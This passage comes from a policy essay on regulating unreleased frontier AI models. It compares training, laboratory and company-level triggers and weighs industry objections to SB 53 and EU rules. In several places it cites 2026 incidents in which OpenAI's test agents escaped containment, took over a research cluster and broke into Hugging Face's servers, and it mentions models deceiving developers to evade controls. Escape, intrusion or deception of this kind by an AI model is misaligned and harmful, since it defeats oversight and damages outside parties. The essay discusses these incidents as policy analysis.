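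Legislators added SB 1047's $100 million condition so that the law would not extend to ordinary companies as computing became cheaper. But the condition would also have exempted dangerous models. If cloud prices halved, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $60 million, and the law would not cover the resulting model even though it would be just as capable.

Regulators can adjust compute thresholds. SB 1047 provided for yearly updates, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by their relevant capabilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this gives a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one could bring it under the law. They also accept that the most powerful models of the next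 few years will probably exceed any compute threshold set today. Compute can still identify the largest projects, even if it is a poor measure of how dangerous each one is.

### Rules for the laboratory

Stix and colleagues looked to several safety-critical industries for lessons about internal AI, mainly those dealing with biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where harm can spread as quickly and irreversibly as they fear it could with AI. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) regulates the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which means modifying, growing, storing, transporting, destroying or otherwise using them behind containment measures. It applies to laboratories even if they never intend to sell anything. EU chemicals law, by contrast, eases its rules for small-scale research.

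A laboratory that wants to start such work has to go through these steps:

1. Assess the risks to health and the environment, and assign the work to one of four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4). If the class is in doubt, the laboratory must apply the stricter measures unless the authority accepts evidence for milder ones.
2. Apply the containment measures for that class, and review them regularly.
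3. Notify the authority before using the premises for the first time.
4. Wait, if the class requires it. Class 1 work needs no further notification. Class 2 work needs one, and can begin at once in premises already cleared for that class or a higher one. In other premises it can begin after 45 days unless the authority objects. Class 3 and 4 work needs written consent, which the authority must give or refuse within 45 days for premises already cleared for that class, and within 90 days for others.
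5. Have an emergency plan in place if a failure of containment could seriously endanger people outside.
6. Report accidents immediately, and tell the authority about changes that could significantly affect the risk.

The authority inspects laboratories and can suspend or stop their work. An accident means a significant unintended release that could endanger health or the environment, so the laboratory must report it even if nobody is hurt. A similar rule for AI would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' July escape before anyone worked out how much damage they had done.

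The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies when genetically modified organisms leave containment. A company needs written consent before it grows a modified crop in a trial field, even if it will not sell the harvest. The authority has 90 days to answer, and the member state must consult the public. Selling the crop later falls under a separate part of the directive. Supplying modified organisms to another laboratory does not count as placing them on the market if the recipient will keep them contained. The EU is revising the rules on marketing modified micro-organisms, according to the European Parliament's *Placing on the market of genetically modified micro-organisms*. Inf'OGM (2026), a campaign site, reports that negotiations could begin in early 2027.

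This sequence of laboratory, field trial and market could help classify a model shared only with partners. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview under restrictive terms, much as one laboratory supplies another. But the partners used it on their own software, and an ordinary company's network lacks a laboratory's containment. Their use was therefore closer to a field trial, and a law built on this sequence would require consent before the first partner got access.

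### What copying the laboratory rules would involve

The directive's first step is harder to copy for AI. Legislators can list the techniques that count as genetic modification, and microbiologists have long experience of matching containment to organisms. An AI developer would have to classify a test before knowing what the model could do. OpenAI, for example, overestimated its containment in July. The directive's rule for doubtful cases would help, because the developer would have to use the stricter measures until evidence justified relaxing them.

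Waiting for consent would also cause a long delay. An authority can take 90 days to decide on a high-risk laboratory, which is longer than the two-month average lead that METR estimated for internal models. However, much of the directive's procedure concerns the premises. An AI authority could approve a secure test environment once and let the developer test later models there after notifying it, as laboratories do with class 2 work. Only the riskiest tests would need consent each time.

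Oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration starts later than under the directive, before the first trial in people, and the agency receives results while the trial continues. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, which suits a regulator that examines one product at a time. AI models change much faster. Drug trials also require the consent of the volunteers who bear the risk, whereas nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

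Nuclear plants are more like AI laboratories because an accident can harm outsiders. A plant needs a licence for its particular site, security-cleared staff and formally trained operators. Kwon and Casper point out that its resident inspectors also have real-time access to monitoring data. With similar access, an official could see the research model at work, including in experiments that never led to a product. But governments would need inspectors who understand AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments have too few. A developer can also copy a model to another data centre, whereas a reactor stays in one place.

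### Putting the duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they suggest that a law could instead count only spending on computing.

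They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Some dangers at an AI company likewise do not come from any one model. A spy could steal the design of a powerful new algorithm, or an insider could sabotage the systems that keep the company safe. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

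A law of this kind does not have to define when a model is new. The company would report regularly on dangerous abilities or tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions, such as using a new form of training likely to make its systems much more capable. This suits the staff assistant, which may change every week and never be launched. But the company would still judge which decisions were major, just as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice judge which changes are material. Legislators would also have to decide when each duty is due, because the trigger only determines who has duties.

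SB 53 already combines the two approaches, since a company comes under the law by training a large model but then has duties that go beyond that model. A spending test would close the gap left by SB 53's revenue test. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, a company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, would be covered once it spent $1 billion. A company such as Google would have the problem of separating advanced AI research from the rest of its research budget.

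Companies might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such structures, and that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt would be obvious. If a smaller company spending $200 million could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, their law would not apply to it. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, but think the leading firms would need special rules anyway.

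Another dispute is over who would write the rules. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an idea being considered in the US executive branch. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics expect that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. According to the article, both dangers are manageable if the organisation's governance is designed carefully. However, the firms that know most about internal models would also have the most to lose from strict rules on them.

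### Finding the work and following it abroad

| Case | Training trigger, as in SB 1047 | Laboratory trigger, modelled on the EU directives | Company trigger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model | Duties before training; none added by testing | Duties before testing, with consent if the risk is high | Duties if the developer spends enough |
| Staff assistant | Duties before training and before staff use | Duties before staff use | The same |
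| Research model | Duties before training and before staff use | Duties only under the law of the place where staff run it | The same |
| Partner-only model | Duties before training and before partner access | Duties in the laboratory and before partner access | The same |

When a law is triggered by training, data centre owners can help officials detect training runs. SB 1047 would have required them to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. The smallest computing cluster in the bill had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 11.6 days, which would give the owner some time to notice. These checks would not have covered a developer that trained in its own data centre, because it would not be a customer. Officials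 would then have to rely on the developer, or on signs such as its purchases of chips and electricity.

Laboratory work is harder to find. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2023) describes how the contained-use directive worked between 2019 and 2021. Inspections covered between 6 and 100 per cent of premises, depending on the country, and Ireland reported that some users had not notified their work. Cyprus had approved only one institute since 2018, so its officials wrote to other organisations that might have duties without knowing it. Belgium worried about amateurs who modify organisms at home. No country reported an accident as the directive defines it, which is encouraging, although this record depends partly on laboratories reporting their own failures. An AI test is even easier to hide, since it can run on the same servers as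 ordinary work.

Companies that spend $1 billion a year are the easiest to find, because investors, suppliers and tax authorities see the spending. Officials who know the company could also begin by asking what models it has, which eases the circularity that Kwon and Casper found in the federal evaluation bill.

Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, doubts that traditional regulation can do much about frontier development. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but sees verification as a fundamental obstacle to enforcing rules on development worldwide. The difficulty is greatest for laws triggered by laboratory work, like the EU's contained-use rules, which depend on where the work happens. A biotechnology company that wants to avoid those rules must build and staff a laboratory elsewhere, while an AI developer might only have to run its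 tests in Virginia instead of Dublin.

A developer could not have avoided SB 1047 by moving its servers, because the bill put its duties on the developer. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, any company that did business in California would have had to comply if its models met the thresholds. A law triggered by the company itself could work the same way and also count spending by foreign subsidiaries. Neither kind of American law would do much about a foreign developer with no business in the United States, even if its internal models could attack American computers.

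## The case for keeping duties tied to release

Trade associations, investors and some AI companies think that legal duties should begin only at release. Some of their arguments, if sound, would rule out any duty on internal use, even a duty to report an accident. Others apply only to burdensome duties, such as getting official approval before testing a model. Opponents do not always separate the two kinds of argument. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, told California legislators that SB 1047 would limit competition and slow innovation. A year later it opposed SB 53, although SB 53 does not ban any model and mainly requires developers to write and follow their own rules.

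### Regulating uses instead of development

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it, not by how companies make it. For example, no single law governs the building of computers, but somebody who commits a crime with one is liable. Perault works on AI policy at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In a16z's *What counts as an AI startup*, his colleague Guido Appenzeller says he would leave scientists and researchers alone and regulate a product once it "hits the market", when people can talk about its use.

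In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated*, members of the firm also argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. They would regulate harmful uses until policymakers better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing technology. Reasoning models such as o1 quickly made compute thresholds less reliable, which supports part of this argument.

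Perault's history is selective. The EU regulates personal computers as products, and it regulates laboratories that modify micro-organisms even if they never sell anything. His principle also does not imply that duties should begin at release. Engineers who rely on the staff assistant are using AI, so a law on harmful uses could cover the assistant without any release.

The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a related objection to SB 53, arguing that a law about models treats a model the same whether it supports a hospital or writes recipes. The objection is reasonable for a model with millions of customers and more uses than anyone can list. A model used only inside the company that built it has fewer uses, and the company can find out what they are, so a law that considered context would be easier to apply there.

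The case for a16z's advice to wait until people understand the marginal risks is now somewhat weaker. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues wrote that risks once hypothetical had become serious and documented, and gave the example of models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. There is now some evidence of cyberattacks by models under test, but not yet of a secret speed-up of AI research, so the advice still has some weight there.

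### How many people can use the model

A released model has far more users than an internal one, and some of them will want to do harm. The EU AI Act treats reach as a sign of systemic risk. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model as posing that risk, it can consider whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

Releasing a model can create a much larger risk of misuse than using it only inside the company. Suppose a model has 10 million customers, and each year one in a million uses it to do serious harm. The developer should expect ten such cases a year. If its 2,000 employees misused the model at the same rate, it should expect one case in 500 years. Weaker safeguards inside the company would narrow the gap. But even if they made each employee 100 times as likely as a customer to do serious harm, release would still carry 50 times the risk.

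The larger number of users after release is a good reason to require more before release than before internal use. But this reasoning assumes that people cause the harm. If an agent causes it without anyone asking, the number of agents and what they can reach matter more than the number of users. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in the July evaluation, and no employee wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Theft does not depend on the number of users either, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. After the incidents of 2026, the number of users is still a reason for heavier duties at release, but no longer a reason to have none before.

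### A date that outsiders can see

Officials can usually find out when a company released a model, but internal use often has no clear start. Even Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal use, accept that internal systems change without natural checkpoints. A duty that begins on an uncertain date is hard to obey and enforce.

The complaint has come from companies that use AI as well as those that build it. In *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025), AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, called the Commission's draft examples of placing a model on the market too vague and asked for examples of what definitely does not count. Its members thought that supplying a model to another company in the same corporate group should not count, and cited the statement in the Commission's product-law guide that products made for one's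 own use are not placed on the market. The Federation of German Industries wants the AI Act itself to make clear that transfers within a group do not count.

The banks' worry is understandable, because a bank might modify a model in London, let its Frankfurt subsidiary use it and find that it had become a provider. The Commission's final guidelines, published two months after the banks replied, did not give them the simple rule they wanted. Under them, internal use can trigger a provider's duties if it affects people's rights, as it does when a bank uses its own model to assess loan applications.

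German chambers of commerce make a narrower argument in DIHK's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026). They want to exempt industrial AI with a purely internal purpose from the duty to mark AI-generated content. The argument is strong because marks exist to help people recognise such content, and they do little good when only a factory's machines receive the output.

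These examples show that a carelessly written duty on internal use could burden thousands of firms that will never build a dangerous model. Legislators can avoid that without waiting for release. SB 53, for example, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude nearly every bank.

Regulators can also tie duties to dates other than release. In its 2025 consultation paper, *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the Obligations of Providers*, the AI Office proposed starting a model's life cycle at its large pre-training run. For the purposes of systemic risk, it also proposed treating a developer's later changes as a new model if they used more than about 3 × 10^24 operations. It warned that this approach was especially likely to change, and the final guidelines instead treat a model as the same one throughout its life.

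The proposed limit would have missed most of the changes that worry Kwon and Casper. Engineers who fine-tuned an internal model with 10^22 operations every week would need 300 weeks to reach the limit, even if the office added the changes together. Connecting the model to a new tool would use no training compute.

A legal duty can itself establish when internal use began. Anthropic could date the first internal use of Mythos Preview because it gave the model a 24-hour review. If a law required such a review, every developer it covered would have a dated record of when internal use began. Officials would still have to rely on developers to keep honest records, as tax authorities rely on companies' accounts, and would need some way to check them.

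The remaining argument is that outsiders can see a release but normally cannot see internal use. Outsiders learned of the July attack because the agents broke into another company's computers, and a regulator cannot count on that happening. Anyone who proposes a duty on internal use therefore has to explain how officials would learn of violations. Without audits or protected whistleblowers, the companies that complied would mostly be those that were already careful.

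### Self-interest and existing law

Developers have their own reasons to prevent accidents. They own the computers that a misbehaving agent would damage first, and an accident can delay their research. In July the agents disabled one of OpenAI's servers, and later they took control of one of its research clusters. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview to protect its own systems, although no law required the review.

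The weakness of this argument is that a developer does not bear all the losses. Restarting the evaluations soon after losing a server may have seemed a sensible risk to OpenAI given its own potential losses, but Hugging Face, which suffered the next intrusion, had no say in the decision.

Competition can also weaken a company's caution. Anthropic warned in a letter supporting SB 53 that developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It thought a common legal standard would let them compete without doing so. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because a rule that matches its existing practice costs its rivals more than it costs Anthropic, but its point about incentives could still be right.

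The other argument against new duties is that the law already protects outsiders. In *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of its supposed risks. The discussion appeared on 27 July, six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face.

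Negligence law and the hacking statutes apply to unreleased models, but Hugging Face might struggle to recover its costs under either. Neither gives officials any information before harm occurs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show that existing law can change how a company tests its models, which would be better evidence for Sinofsky's view than anything so far.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet, told legislators that the state already protected employees who report violations, and that SB 53 should not rewrite those rules for a single industry. They liked that existing protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, because that gives everyone a clear line. The expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 saw this as a gap. A company can break its own safety policy and create a danger without violating any law, so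 an employee who reported the danger might have no protection. For example, an engineer could be unprotected when reporting that the company had skipped a planned safety review of a dangerous internal model.

### What the state duties cost

The arguments about cost are stronger against heavy duties than light ones, so it matters what companies already have to do. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied to critics that the bill simply requires companies to be transparent about their approaches. It added that the requirement on internal use directly mirrors a recommendation by Newsom's expert group.

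An unreleased model adds little paperwork under SB 53 apart from the confidential summaries for the state. A large developer must review its published framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet called the quarterly schedule for the summaries unnecessary. They also objected that a company might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident, and that a paperwork error could cost it $1 million. SB 53 partly addresses each complaint, because the schedule is flexible, a developer can amend an incident report when it learns more, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

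They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before the state could penalise it. That grace period would suit a missing web page better than a missing incident report, and the legislature could have treated the two differently.

The Business Software Alliance warned in a letter that SB 53 risked stifling the development of frontier models in California while other places continued to develop them, but it gave no estimate of the cost. Singer and colleagues, writing a year after the law passed, describe striking advances in AI over that year in areas from mathematics to coding. In August 2026 OpenAI, a member of the alliance, asked California to strengthen the law. Together, these suggest that the cost of compliance has been small enough for the largest developers to bear, though neither measures that cost, and AI might have advanced faster without the law.

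The alliance was also criticising a stricter bill than the one that passed. Before the final vote, legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also kept developers' risk assessments of internal models out of public view. SB 53's first year therefore provides little evidence of what audits or approvals would cost.

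One of these concessions had an effect that nobody seems to have intended. The alliance had complained that the bill defined a critical safety incident so broadly that a clerical error giving an employee brief access to a model's weights would count. Legislators then limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the earlier version, losing control of a model counted if it led to property damage, not only if it led to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get past controls counted even if this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The July attack would have been more likely to qualify under that version. A year after the amendment, a state official said the attack did not meet the threshold. The alliance was right that too many trivial reports would not make anyone safer, but an exception for harmless clerical errors would have dealt with its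 example.

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault argues that complex rules burden companies with fewer resources more, because they have to take engineers away from their products to comply. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from most duties. The Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet criticised that threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small entity can build a powerful model. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both objections, but a duty on internal models limited to reporting serious incidents would come close, since it would cost a company nothing until something went wrong.

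Perault wants thresholds based on a company's impact and market presence instead of training cost or computing power. These would not work for internal models, because a company that sells nothing has no market presence, however dangerous its models are.

a16z argues on its podcast that uncertainty about regulation already discourages companies from releasing open-source models. By the same reasoning, duties that begin only at release give a developer a reason to keep a model inside the company, where it can still profit from it. This incentive is probably weak for a model that could earn billions from customers, but stronger for a research model with uncertain sales. A light duty on internal use would reduce the incentive.

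### Safety research without safeguards

Safety researchers often need models without the usual safeguards, such as helpful-only versions and model organisms. A rule designed to keep dangerous models away from people could stop research meant to make models safer.

Requiring approval before each test would do the most damage. Suppose a developer tests six snapshots of a model over three months, one every two weeks. If an authority had to approve each test, and took the 45 days that EU law allows for high-risk work in a laboratory already cleared for it, six consecutive applications would take 270 days. Companies would probably test less often, or test only the final model, when problems are more expensive to correct. The incidents of 2026 have not weakened this argument.

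This argument does not justify exempting safety tests from every duty, because the July attack, the best-documented harm so far, began in safety testing.

SB 53 restricts researchers less than the objection implies. It does not require approval for any experiment, and its reporting requirement excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a team can train a model to deceive and test whether it does without reporting the result. The exclusion does not cover a model that deceives its developer during some other test, where researchers would learn something unexpected.

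### Reports that could leak

A report on an unreleased model can contain information that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet warned that, without "ironclad safeguards", the quarterly summaries could make the public less safe. The Business Software Alliance similarly feared that published safety protocols might become a "roadmap for bad actors". Neither letter cites such a leak, but the reports they discuss did not yet exist.

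The danger depends on what the company hands over. A published framework that explains who approves internal use would not help a thief much. A foreign government that obtained a confidential summary might learn that a model can find new software flaws, and would then know which company to target. A thief who obtained the weights would have the model itself.

The trade associations quoted Newsom's expert group to support their objection to the summaries. But the quoted passage advises care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities and says that general details about risks can be public. A summary that only selected officials can read is compatible with that advice.

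European industry has a stronger case, because the Commission can demand much more. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected to draft rules that let officials obtain source code, weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The association feared that experts who evaluated several competing companies might carry secrets from one to another. The draft told the Commission only to take the experts' security protocols into account. The association wanted the rules to require such protocols, and to require experts to delete what they had received when their contracts ended.

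CCIA Europe also objected to a power to make developers switch off logging of evaluators' activity. It pointed out that the AI Act requires developers to protect their most capable models, and logs are part of that protection. The July attack strengthens this objection. Investigators worked out what OpenAI's agents had done largely from records of their activity. If such a model escaped while evaluators were testing it without logs, investigators might not be able to reconstruct what happened. The Commission kept the power in its final regulation, along with employee-level access.

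These concerns also apply to released models, because the Commission has the same powers over models on the market and their weights can be just as valuable to a thief. They are therefore a better reason to make inspections safer than to make duties start later. CCIA Europe itself suggested safer methods, including access through an interface before any request for weights, and controlled environments where logging stays on. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive documents on the premises.

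The need for secrecy can even be a reason to impose a duty before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to cover valuable algorithms, among other things, and such an algorithm needs protection from the day someone discovers it, which may be years before any product uses it.

### Moving the work elsewhere

A developer can train and test a model almost anywhere, but it has to supply European customers in Europe. This may be the best practical argument for tying duties to release. The EU can cut off a company that ignores its rules from hundreds of millions of customers, but it can do little about a research model in Virginia. Strict European rules on internal use might persuade developers to close their engineering offices in Dublin, which would eliminate jobs in Europe without making it safer.

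The argument that these duties would drive companies away is weaker for California, where leading developers have their headquarters and much of their staff. Chamber of Progress, in its letter warning that SB 1047 would slow innovation, praised the state's engineering talent and universities as unmatched in the world. If that is true, a few reports a year will not make companies leave. Moving to another state would also achieve less than it would have in 2025, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

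A company might accept quarterly reports but move its riskiest tests to another country if each test needed months of official review. The incidents of 2026 don't show whether this would happen, since no government required approval of that kind. They do show that an agent running in one country can attack servers in another, so outsiders get little protection from being in a different country.

A regulator that can exclude a company from a market can use that power to enforce duties that begin before release. The EU requires some developers to notify it of a planned model during training, and it can penalise them once they sell it. This works only if the developer eventually wants to sell something, but most do.

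### Prior approval and lighter duties

The case against prior approval still mostly holds after the incidents of 2026. Approval would slow safety tests, could require developers to hand over sensitive details, and would give companies the strongest reason to move their work elsewhere. Officials would also have to judge tests that the developers themselves might misunderstand. If officials had read OpenAI's plan for July, they would probably have trusted the containment, as OpenAI did.

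The same objections are much weaker against a duty to report an escape or to decide in advance who can stop a test. Neither duty would delay a safe experiment, and an incident report need not include a model's weights or the details of its training. The best remaining objection, raised by the Business Software Alliance, is that a short deadline takes people away from handling an ongoing incident. A brief first notice with a fuller report later would reduce that problem, and SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

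An approval could also have required the developer to stop the run if its agents reached the internet, and to tell the authority before restarting. That might have helped, because the agents reached the internet days before they entered Hugging Face's servers. But a law could require the same of every frontier developer without making anyone wait for permission to begin.
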